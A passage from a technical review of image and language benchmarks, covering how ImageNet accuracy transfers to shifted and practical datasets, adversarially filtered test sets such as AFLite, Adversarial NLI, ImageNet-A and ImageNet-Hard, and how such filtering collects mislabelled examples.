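Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy),

which is a straight line on the probit scale. If α/γ is 0.7, classifiers that scored 90 and 95 percent on the old data score 81.5 and 87.5 on the new. Both lose accuracy, but the gap between them grows from 5 points to 6.

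The argument holds only if the change in the data is unrelated to what the classifiers learned. It therefore doesn't apply to new data where a particular shortcut fails, because a classifier that relies on that shortcut will lose more accuracy than one that doesn't.

The linear relationship fails in some cases. In one dataset, the task is to detect tumours in tissue samples from several hospitals. Models that scored 95 percent on samples from the hospitals in their training data scored between about 50 percent (chance) and 95 percent on samples from a new hospital. Hospitals stain and photograph tissue differently, and models seem to differ in how much they depend on those details. Adding random noise to CIFAR-10 images also weakened the relationship, to an R² of 0.44, but the R² was 0.93 when the noise had the same statistical structure as the images. The relationship also failed on a version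 of the wildlife data that split training and test images differently.

*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that the relationship can even reverse: when the training data combines wrong labels with many irrelevant features, models that do better on the old data can do worse on new data. ImageNet has many wrong labels, but this reversal does not appear among the 219 models on ImageNetV2, though ImageNetV2 is so similar to the original that this is only a mild test.

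In *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, Shirali and Hardt collected new pictures for ImageNet's classes by searching web captions, without anyone choosing pictures by how they looked. ImageNet models did significantly worse on these pictures, which Shirali and Hardt attribute to ImageNet's images being unusually typical of their classes. The models' ranking stayed stable, according to Freiesleben and Zezulka.

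A higher ImageNet score is a good sign that a model will also do better on other web photographs of the same classes, but it does not predict how well the model will do. Models of the same generation scored 11 to 14 points lower on ImageNetV2 than on ImageNet, and 40 to 45 points lower on ObjectNet.

### Fine-tuning on twelve web datasets

Most people who use ImageNet models want to recognise other classes, so they have to train the network further. In *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2018), Kornblith, Shlens and Le tested 16 networks with ImageNet accuracies between 71.6 and 80.8 percent on 12 other datasets. These include images of food, birds, cars, aircraft, pets, flowers, textures and scenes, and each dataset has between 2,040 and 75,750 training images. Because a percentage point of accuracy means more at 99 percent than at 50, Kornblith and colleagues converted accuracies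 to log odds, log(p/(1 − p)), before averaging over the datasets.

The correlation between ImageNet accuracy and average accuracy on the 12 datasets was 0.96 when the networks were fine-tuned. It was 0.99 when the networks were left unchanged and only a simple classifier was trained on their final internal representation of each image.

Kornblith and colleagues found the correlation of 0.99 after training all 16 networks on ImageNet with the same settings. When they used the developers' published versions instead, the correlation was low and not statistically significant. They traced this to four training choices, including label smoothing and dropout, two common techniques for preventing overfitting. These choices changed ImageNet accuracy by less than a point, but without fine-tuning, their effect on the other datasets was about as large as the difference between the best and worst of the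 16 networks. A small gain on ImageNet can therefore come from a change that makes the network's representation less useful for other datasets. Fine-tuning the whole network removed most of this effect.

Even a strong correlation doesn't show that the network is reusing what it learned from ImageNet. Inception v4 scored 93.3 percent on the car dataset after fine-tuning and 92.7 percent when trained on it from scratch. On aircraft, the figures were 89.0 and 88.8 percent. ImageNet has only ten broad classes of car, while the car dataset has 196 makes and models, so ImageNet training may not have produced the features needed to tell those apart. Architectures with better ImageNet scores still tended to do better on both datasets.

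### Fine-tuning on six practical datasets

The images in all 12 of those datasets came from the web, often through keyword searches like those used for ImageNet. In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?* (2023), Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt chose six datasets whose makers had collected the images for a practical purpose. They fine-tuned 19 networks, from AlexNet, which scores 57 percent on ImageNet, to a 2022 network that scores 83 percent, and extensively adjusted the training settings for each one.

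The weakest networks did worse on most of the tasks, so ImageNet accuracy looked like a good predictor over the full range. The table covers only networks that scored above 70 percent on ImageNet. The slope is the average gain on the new task for each point gained on ImageNet, with every task scored from 0 to 100.

| Images | Task | Correlation | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microscope images of cells | Identify proteins | 0.26 | 0.29 |
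| Camera traps | Name the animal | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Skin lesions | Detect melanoma | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| Cassava leaves | Identify the disease | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Retinas | Grade diabetic eye disease | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Satellite images | Classify land use | 0.05 | 0.00 |

A slope of 0.01 means that a network 10 points better on ImageNet is, on average, 0.1 points better at grading retinas. On the protein images, the average gain for the same ImageNet difference is 2.9 points.

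The two largest slopes are also the least certain. If about 16 of the 19 networks score above 70 percent, the correlations imply standard errors of about 0.3 for proteins and 0.2 for camera traps, so either slope could be zero. For skin, leaves and retinas, the standard errors are about 0.05 or less, so the data rule out a gain close to one point for each point gained on ImageNet.

### Checking for a ceiling

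The slopes could be flat because scores are already near their maximum, as on a well-known dataset of handwritten digits, where a network with a mediocre ImageNet score already gets 99 percent. Fang and colleagues therefore looked for evidence that higher scores were possible. Four of their datasets came from Kaggle, a website that hosts prediction contests, so they could compare their networks with the winners.

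Both tasks had room for improvement, but better ImageNet architectures didn't produce those gains. On the retina images, the winning entry scored 93.6 out of 100. Fang and colleagues retrained three of their networks with larger images, more varied distortions of the training images and extra data, and the scores rose by at least 3 points, to 89.6 for ResNet-50 and 89.0 for the larger ResNet-152. At a slope of 0.01, a 3-point gain would require ImageNet accuracy to rise by 300 points. On the cassava leaves, the winning team's single networks scored between 88.8 and 89.5 percent, and a small network designed for phones nearly matched the best of them. Combining the networks raised the score to 91.3 percent.

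The satellite images are an exception. Their slope of 0.00 probably does reflect a ceiling, because every network that scored above 60 percent on ImageNet scored more than 98.5 percent on them, and most scored above 99.

Fang and colleagues ruled out some other explanations as well. Their training sets were about as large as those in the 2018 study. They also repeated its experiment on CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, and again found a strong correlation with ImageNet accuracy. Neither their procedure nor the small number of classes can therefore account for the flat slopes. A narrow range of ImageNet scores can weaken a correlation, but the 16 networks of 2018 covered a range of only 9 points. (Averaging over 12 datasets did help that study, since it removes much of the chance variation that affects a single dataset.)

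The remaining possible explanation is the difference between the images. The practical datasets are further from ImageNet than the web datasets are, by a standard statistical measure of distance. Mohamud and Brink (2025), in *An empirical study of task and feature correlations in the reuse of pre-trained models*, show in a controlled setting why that could matter. They trained networks to read the left-hand digit in a picture of two, then retrained only the last layer to read the right-hand one. This worked better when the right-hand digit depended more closely on the left-hand one.

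Distance from ImageNet can't be the whole explanation. The protein task has the steepest slope, even though its microscope images of cells look nothing like ImageNet's photographs. The cassava task uses ordinary natural photographs of leaves, but its slope is near zero. The choice of measure also affects the trend, which was stronger on the melanoma task when Fang and colleagues used plain accuracy instead of the contest's measure.

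The distinction between web and practical images is therefore a useful warning, but it has not been established as a cause. A better ImageNet score is useful to someone fine-tuning a network on web photographs of objects. For a medical or agricultural task, it predicts little once the network's ImageNet accuracy is above about 70 percent, and results on other practical datasets are a better guide. Fang and colleagues found that, on five of the six tasks, a network's average score on the other practical datasets helped predict its result even after they accounted for ImageNet accuracy.

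### Retraining on a different dataset

Training networks from scratch on a new dataset is the best test of whether ImageNet led researchers to better methods, because those networks can't have learned ImageNet's labelling habits. Kornblith and colleagues also trained their 16 networks this way on each of the 12 web datasets. The correlation between accuracy on these datasets and accuracy on ImageNet was only 0.55. It was 0.86 for the larger datasets, but for the seven with fewer than 10,000 images it was 0.29 and not statistically significant.

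Salaudeen and Hardt (2024), in *ImageNot*, used a dataset as large as ImageNet but different in almost every other respect. ImageNot has 1,000 classes, none of them in ImageNet, and 1,000 training images per class. A program chose the images from a huge web collection by comparing their captions with the definition of the class. No person checked the labels, so many are wrong. A network trained to tell the two datasets apart was right 97 percent of the time.

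Salaudeen and Hardt retrained nine architectures, from AlexNet to networks of the early 2020s. Since they already knew the ImageNet order, they could have kept adjusting the training until the networks ranked as expected. To prevent this, they set the same number of training runs for every network beforehand. The networks ranked in exactly the same order as on ImageNet.

They also compared gains by dividing each network's accuracy by AlexNet's. These ratios were nearly equal on the two datasets, with a slope of 1.01 and a correlation of 0.99. The gains in percentage points can still differ, as a comparison of the weakest and strongest networks shows. The ImageNot figures are approximate.

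| | ImageNet | ImageNot |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, accuracy in percent | 57 | 40 |
| EfficientNetV2, accuracy in percent | 85 | 60 |
| Gain in points | 28 | 20 |
| Ratio of the two accuracies | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Share of AlexNet's errors removed | 65% | 33% |

Wrong labels could produce this pattern. If 30 percent of ImageNot's test labels were impossible to predict, every network would score 70 percent of what it would score on clean labels. Accuracies of 57 and 85 percent would become 40 and 60. The gain would shrink from 28 points to 20, while the ratio between the two accuracies would stay the same, without any change in how well the networks recognise objects. This is only a possible explanation, because ImageNot's classes and images also differ from ImageNet's in difficulty.

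The result makes it unlikely that the advantage of newer architectures depends on ImageNet's artefacts. The order in which ImageNet's workers approved pictures, or the names used in its search queries, can't help a network that wasn't trained on ImageNet. The gain may still not be entirely due to better object recognition, because ImageNot must have artefacts of its own, and a network that is better at learning regularities in general may also be better at learning those. Liu and He's results suggest this is possible. When they trained different architectures to identify which dataset an image came from, AlexNet scored 77.8 percent and the much newer ConvNeXt scored 84.7 percent.

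ImageNot also consists of web images, with a million for training. Fang and colleagues cite a study in which 500 architectures were trained from scratch on another group of datasets, several of them not from the web. Accuracy on those datasets correlated poorly with accuracy on ImageNet. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet's rankings, unlike its scores, carry over to other image benchmarks. The evidence they cite, which includes the 12 web datasets and ImageNot, supports this conclusion for large collections of web photographs. The ranking of methods can be quite different with only a few thousand images or with images from a microscope.

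### Models pretrained on more than ImageNet

Many current image models learn from far larger collections than ImageNet before being tested on it, which changes what an ImageNet score measures. Miller and colleagues saw an early sign of this on CIFAR-10. They had networks trained on ImageNet label CIFAR-10 images without any training on CIFAR-10. These networks lost less accuracy between the original test set and a repeat of it with new images than networks trained on CIFAR-10 did. Part of the usual drop therefore seems to come from learning patterns specific to the original data. The ImageNet-trained networks still lost some accuracy, so the new images were probably harder for them as well. After fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, they lost their advantage and followed the same linear trend between original and new accuracy as ordinary CIFAR-10 networks.

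Fang and colleagues compared ImageNet versions of two architectures with versions from CLIP, a family of models trained on web images and their captions. CLIP's wider pretraining helped on the camera-trap, protein and cassava-leaf tasks but brought no consistent benefit on the other three.

*BioBench* (2025) measures how well the ImageNet ranking of 46 modern models matches their ranking on ecology tasks, such as identifying plants or recognising individual beluga whales. Some of the models were trained on labelled images, some on unlabelled images and some on images with text. Among models above 75 percent on ImageNet, the ImageNet ranking no longer predicted the other rankings. Leaving out the weaker models inevitably reduces the correlation somewhat, because the remaining scores are more similar. But the result agrees with the flat slopes on practical datasets, which a narrow range of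 scores doesn't explain.

Retesting gives a more favourable picture. *CNS-Bench* (2025) tests classifiers on images with gradually stronger disturbances. Classifiers that were more accurate on the original images also tended to be more accurate on the disturbed ones. Larger models lost less accuracy, but their higher original accuracy accounted for this. Among models of one family with the same original accuracy, the larger ones did slightly worse on the disturbed images (partial correlation −0.36).

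A model may also have to detect when an image belongs to none of its classes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) compares 54 models on this task and finds that detection performance closely follows ImageNet accuracy among weak and middling models. Among models with ImageNet accuracy of about 75 percent or higher, detection performance varies much more between models with similar accuracy, and pretraining data matter more.

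## Test sets made of the examples that models fail

As scores on SNLI and ImageNet approached their limits, researchers in both fields tried dropping the examples that models solve easily, hoping this would also remove the examples a shortcut can solve. Gururangan and colleagues' Hard examples are an early case, selected with a weak hypothesis-only model. Later test builders used far stronger models. That makes a test harder, but it also tends to keep mislabelled examples, because even a perfect model fails an example whose recorded label is wrong.

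### Removing what simple classifiers can predict

The best-known filtering method for language data is AFLite, which *WinoGrande* (2019) introduced for a set of pronoun puzzles. Earlier methods retrained a large model in every round of filtering. AFLite trains one only once and then relies on cheap classifiers:

1. Fine-tune a large model on a small part of the data, and set that part aside.
2. Use the model to convert every remaining example into a list of numbers, its internal representation.
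3. Split the examples at random many times. Each time, train a simple classifier on the representations in one part and have it predict the labels in the other.
4. Give each example a predictability score, the share of these predictions that match its label.
5. Remove the examples with the highest scores, up to a fixed number per round, as long as their scores reach a threshold.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until too few examples reach the threshold or the dataset has shrunk to a chosen size.

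The main advantage of building a test set from examples that models fail is that nobody has to identify an artefact in advance. But this method does not distinguish examples that are easy because of an artefact from those that are easy for legitimate reasons.

*Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2020) applied AFLite to SNLI, with RoBERTa as the large model, and kept 92,000 of the 550,000 training examples. The table gives accuracy in percent. The last two columns are for models trained on 92,000 examples, chosen at random or by the filter. The human figures come from SNLI's five original annotators.

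| | All of SNLI | Random sample | Filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESIM with ELMo | 88.7 | 86.0 | 51.9 |
| BERT | 91.3 | 87.6 | 57.0 |
| RoBERTa | 92.6 | 88.3 | 62.6 |
| RoBERTa, hypothesis only | 72.0 | 70.4 | 48.5 |
| People | 88.1 | 88.1 | 77.8 |

RoBERTa lost 30 points, and the smaller training set explains only about 4 of them. The gain from ESIM to RoBERTa grew from 3.9 points to 10.7, mostly because the scores moved towards 50 percent. On the probit scale, the gain was 0.24 before filtering and 0.27 after. The result on ImageNet was similar. When Le Bras and colleagues kept only the 40 percent of images that were hardest to predict, EfficientNet-B7's accuracy fell from 84.4 to 63.5 percent. Its lead over the much smaller EfficientNet-B0 grew from 8.1 points to 13.3, or from 0.30 to 0.34 on the probit scale.

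The filter seems to remove some examples that teach shortcuts. On HANS's non-entailed subsequence pairs, RoBERTa scored 46.3 percent after training on a less heavily filtered version of SNLI with 182,000 examples, compared with 28.2 percent after training on all of SNLI and 19.6 percent after training on a random sample of the same size as the filtered version.

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, applied AFLite to the evaluation examples but not the training data. They used each of 18 models in turn as the filter. Most models scored 80 to 90 percent on MultiNLI, but none scored above 45 percent on the examples left by the strongest filter, a version of the language model DeBERTa. The models' ranking also changed with the filter. Some of that is chance, since small differences decide the ranking when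 nearly all the scores lie between 35 and 45 percent. But all except the weakest models fell several places on the examples they had filtered themselves, and none rose.

The models in Le Bras and colleagues' table stayed in the same order, even though the researchers used RoBERTa to filter the data. One likely reason is that they retrained every model on filtered data, whereas the models that Phang and colleagues tested had learned the ordinary clues, which tend to mislead on filtered examples.

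### Writing hypotheses until a model errs

Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, had people write examples to make a model fail. A Mechanical Turk worker read a short passage, the premise, and wrote a hypothesis to fit a given label. The worker then saw the model's answer. If the model was right, the worker tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later ones. If the model was wrong, two other people checked the label, and a third broke ties. Only examples that passed this check could enter the test set.

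One passage describes a goose that ran onto a rugby field while the crowd chanted its name. The hypothesis was that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name. This follows from the passage, but the model answered "neutral".

In the first round, the workers tried to write examples that a BERT model trained on SNLI and MultiNLI would get wrong. In the second and third, they did the same with groups of RoBERTa models also trained on examples from earlier rounds. The table gives accuracy in percent for models trained on all the data, including all three rounds. XLNet is another pretrained language model of the time.

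| Model | SNLI | MultiNLI, matched | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 90.4 | 86.0 | 57.4 | 48.3 | 43.5 |
| XLNet | 91.8 | 89.6 | 67.6 | 50.7 | 48.3 |
| RoBERTa | 92.6 | 91.0 | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 |
| RoBERTa, hypothesis only | 71.4 | 60.2 | 49.7 | 46.3 | 42.8 |

RoBERTa led XLNet by 6.2 points in the round aimed at BERT, and trailed it by 1.8 and 3.9 points in the rounds aimed at RoBERTa. The 1.8-point deficit could be due to chance, since each test set has only 1,000 or 1,200 examples. Still, the pattern matches Phang and colleagues' finding with AFLite that a test is hardest for the model used to build it.

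The old clues no longer helped. A hypothesis-only RoBERTa trained on SNLI and MultiNLI scored 29 to 33 percent, no better than guessing. But a version also trained on the new hypotheses scored 43 to 50 percent, so those hypotheses have clues of their own. In the last two rounds, the full RoBERTa, which also sees the premises, scored only about 2 points higher than this version.

Adversarial NLI has stayed difficult for longer than most tests of its age. In 2024, none of the six models that Madaan and colleagues tested scored above 70 percent on the third round. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (November 2026) reports that Grok 4.7, a reasoning model, averaged 77.9 percent over the three rounds. It scored 71.8 percent on MultiNLI, so examples written to defeat BERT and RoBERTa were no harder for it than ordinary ones. Both figures come from the first 400 examples of each task. Part of the difference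 may also be due to Adversarial NLI's better-checked labels, as many of MultiNLI's are open to dispute.

### ImageNet-A and ImageNet-Hard

Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues built ImageNet-A from new photographs in *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019), because filtering ImageNet's own test images would have left some classes empty. They chose 200 ImageNet classes among which a mix-up would be a serious error, such as calling a Persian cat a candle, and downloaded images of them from iNaturalist, Flickr and a search engine. They then ran two ResNet-50 networks on ten crops of each image, and deleted the image if either network classified any crop correctly or gave the right class a probability above 15 percent. They kept at most 15 images showing the same confusion between two classes, then picked by hand clear images that each showed a single class.

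For dragonflies, the team started with 81,413 images. They kept the 8,925 that the networks got wrong, reduced these to 1,452 by limiting repeated confusions, and selected 80 of those. The finished set has 7,500 images. Many of the failures involve typical surroundings. For example, classifiers strongly associated snow with shovels and feeders with hummingbirds.

A newly trained ResNet-50 scored 2.2 percent on ImageNet-A, although ordinary classifiers score 90 percent or more on ImageNet's own images of the same classes. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that people score about 90 percent. ResNet-152 scored 6.1 percent, and the vision transformer DeiT-base scored 28.2 percent. By November 2026, the test was nearly solved. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) reports that the best of 103 public image models scored 91.5 percent on a sample of 600 images.

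*ImageNet-Hard* (2023) argues that sets like ImageNet-A no longer challenge models trained on web images and captions when the models are shown the best crop of each picture. Clutter had caused many of the earlier failures. The paper therefore tested CLIP ViT-L/14, one of the strongest models of that kind, on 324 differently zoomed and positioned crops of every image, and kept only the images it got wrong every time. The resulting 10,980 images come from ImageNet and several related sets of photographs and sketches. Because of this selection, CLIP ViT-L/14 was certain to score close to zero at release. The best of the 103 models in 2026 scores 42.2 percent.

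In Guo's comparison of 103 models, CLIP ViT-L/14 ranks last on ImageNet-Hard and ResNet-50 ranks last on the ImageNet-A sample. Each was used to select the images for that test set, and each ranks below AlexNet, which is far weaker than either on ordinary images. Comparing other models with the one used to select the images is therefore meaningless.

### Wrong labels among the failures

A failure screen is a rule that keeps the examples that chosen models get wrong. Guo measured how many wrong labels such screens collect by running them on ImageNet's validation images, whose label errors are known from ReImageNet. The original label is wrong for 11.1 percent of these images, excluding the few on which ReImageNet's annotators were unsure. All 66 supervised classifiers that Guo used as filters miss the same 1,892 of the 50,000 images, or 3.8 percent, and 61 percent of those have a wrong label.

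Let π be the share of wrong labels among all images, f the share of images that survive the screen, and c the share of wrongly labelled images that survive. Out of N images, πcN are then wrongly labelled survivors, and fN are survivors of any kind. The share of wrong labels among the survivors is

θ = πc/f.

Solving for c gives

c = θf/π = 0.61 × 0.038 / 0.111 = 0.21.

About 21 percent of the wrongly labelled images survive. For the correctly labelled ones, the share is

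(1 − θ)f/(1 − π) = 0.39 × 0.038 / 0.889 = 0.017,

or under 2 percent. A wrong label makes an image about 12 times as likely to pass.

A mild screen does less damage. Since c cannot exceed 1, θ cannot exceed π/f. SNLI's Hard part keeps a third of the test examples, so wrong labels can be at most three times as common there as in SNLI as a whole, and Vu and colleagues found no increase at all. On ImageNet, the images that a single ResNet-50 misses make up 23.5 percent of the set, and 27.6 percent of them have wrong labels. As Guo added more models to the screen, each halving of the survivors multiplied the share of wrong labels by about 1.34. Going from 23.5 to 3.8 percent takes about 2.6 halvings, which gives

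27.6 × 1.34^2.6 = 59 percent,

close to the 61 percent measured.

Another 26 percent of the surviving images are also of little use to a test builder, because they have a correct label but show several labelled objects, so a model may have named a different one. Only 11 percent are correctly labelled images of a single object for which no classifier named any class that is present.

The 61 percent is approximate because model suggestions may have influenced ReImageNet's annotators. The ReaL labels give 69 percent. On ImageNetV2, Anzaku and colleagues' labels give 67 percent, compared with 11.9 percent for the whole set. Model suggestions may have influenced those labels too, but the bias would have to be very large to explain a fivefold increase.

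Language data have a similar problem. Phang and colleagues looked at the five labels that annotators gave each SNLI and MultiNLI example, and found that annotators agreed less on the examples left by stronger filters. Agreement was consistently high on the examples that AFLite removed in its first round. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether the remaining examples were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. The fall in human accuracy on filtered SNLI, from 88.1 to 77.8 percent, is another sign of this lower agreement, since it comes from the same kind of labels.

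In Adversarial NLI, about half of the apparent model failures did not pass a check by other people. Over the three rounds, the models disagreed with the writer's label on 18.5 percent of the examples, and the checkers confirmed a model error in 9.5 percent. Nie and colleagues report that an expert judged 3 to 4 percent of the confirmed examples ambiguous or debatable.

### Label errors in the released test sets

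ImageNet-Hard's screen collected bad labels. The paper reports removing 2,280 images with debatable labels and estimates that 14.7 percent of the rest were still faulty. Guo matched 5,464 of the images taken from ImageNet to usable ReImageNet labels. For 32 percent of these, none of the answers that ImageNet-Hard accepts is correct. One annotator also judged 200 images from the sketches and other sources without seeing any model's answer. The annotator could decide on 143 of them and found wrong labels on 41 percent of those. In some of these cases the annotator may have failed to recognise the object, especially in the ObjectNet photographs.

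The same annotator found wrong labels on 10 percent of ImageNet-A's images (interval 5 to 16), about the same rate as in ImageNet itself. The rate is probably this low partly because ImageNet-A's images were selected by hand. When Guo ran a simplified version of the ImageNet-A screen on ImageNet's validation images, without the final hand selection, 24 percent of the remaining images had wrong labels. The 200 classes also had few errors to begin with, at 6.5 percent.

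The 10 percent figure is imprecise because it leaves out 60 of the 200 images, which the annotator marked unclear. Depending on how many of those are wrong, the true share could be from 7 to 37 percent. Guo also tried two language models as judges, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, but they jointly flagged only one of the 14 images that the annotator marked wrong, so their verdict is of little use here.

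Volkov and colleagues estimated minimum numbers of errors in six test sets derived from ImageNet. They used images on which two quite different models, GPT-5.4 and SigLIP 2, give the same answer. On ImageNet images from ImageNet-A's 200 classes, 2.57 percent of these shared answers are wrong by the ReImageNet labels. On ImageNet-A, the two models agree on 3,541 images, and 14.80 percent of their answers contradict the recorded label. If the models are jointly wrong as often as on ImageNet, the excess comes from bad labels:

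(0.1480 − 0.0257) × 3,541 = 433 images.

| Test set | Images | Mislabelled, at least | Percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 10,000 | 436 | 4.4 |
| ImageNet-A | 7,500 | 433 | 5.8 |
| ImageNet-R (art, toys and other renditions) | 30,000 | 456 | 1.5 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 50,889 | 2,861 | 5.6 |
| ObjectNet, shared classes | 18,574 | 436 | 2.3 |
| CounterAnimal (animal photographs) | 13,334 | 293 | 2.2 |

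The assumption is doubtful for ImageNet-A, because its images were chosen for misleading classifiers. Two models may well make the same mistake more often on such images. If so, some of the 433 labels are right and the figure is not a true minimum. The figure is still consistent with the annotator's 10 percent. For ImageNetV2, the real number is probably much higher than 436, given the 11.9 percent found by relabelling.

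### Rankings after correction

Correcting ImageNet-Hard's labels changes the models' scores much more than their ranking. Guo first scored the models leniently, accepting either the original label or any of the corrected classes. On the whole benchmark, the best model rose from 42.2 to 55.5 percent. No model in the top ten moved more than one place. The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) across all 103 models was 0.90, which means that, ignoring ties, about 95 percent of pairs of models stayed in the same order.

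Lenient scoring still gives a model credit for repeating a wrong label. Guo therefore also rescored the models on the 4,767 images from ImageNet in which ReImageNet's annotators found at least one class, and accepted only the classes they found. The best model's accuracy rose from 64.3 to 65.3 percent. It gained credit for 26 percent of its former errors but lost credit for 13 percent of its former successes, because it had named a class that the annotators did not find. No model in the top ten moved by more than two places, and τ was 0.93.

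The corrected answers did change one comparison between groups of models. Guo drew a line through the supervised classifiers to predict ImageNet-Hard accuracy from ImageNet accuracy. On average, 22 models trained on images and text scored 3.7 points below this line with the original answers and 2.1 points above it with the corrected ones. Whether they truly score above the line is uncertain, because many of the corrections came from the two language-model judges. On the half with human corrections, they moved from 12.5 points below the line to 8.4 below. The screen may have put these models at a disadvantage, since CLIP belongs to this group.

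The alternative is to check the images that models miss before using them as a test set. Guo took the 5,735 ImageNet validation images that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers miss, and kept the 444 that show only the labelled class according to both ReaL and ReImageNet. The checked images are still hard: 36 other models averaged 44 percent accuracy on them, compared with 22 percent on all 5,735 and 79 percent on the full validation set. The models' ranking changed more than it did on ImageNet-Hard, by up to eight places, though some of that is chance because there are only 444 images. Of the 1,892 images that all 66 classifiers miss, only 41 pass the same check, which is too few to compare models.
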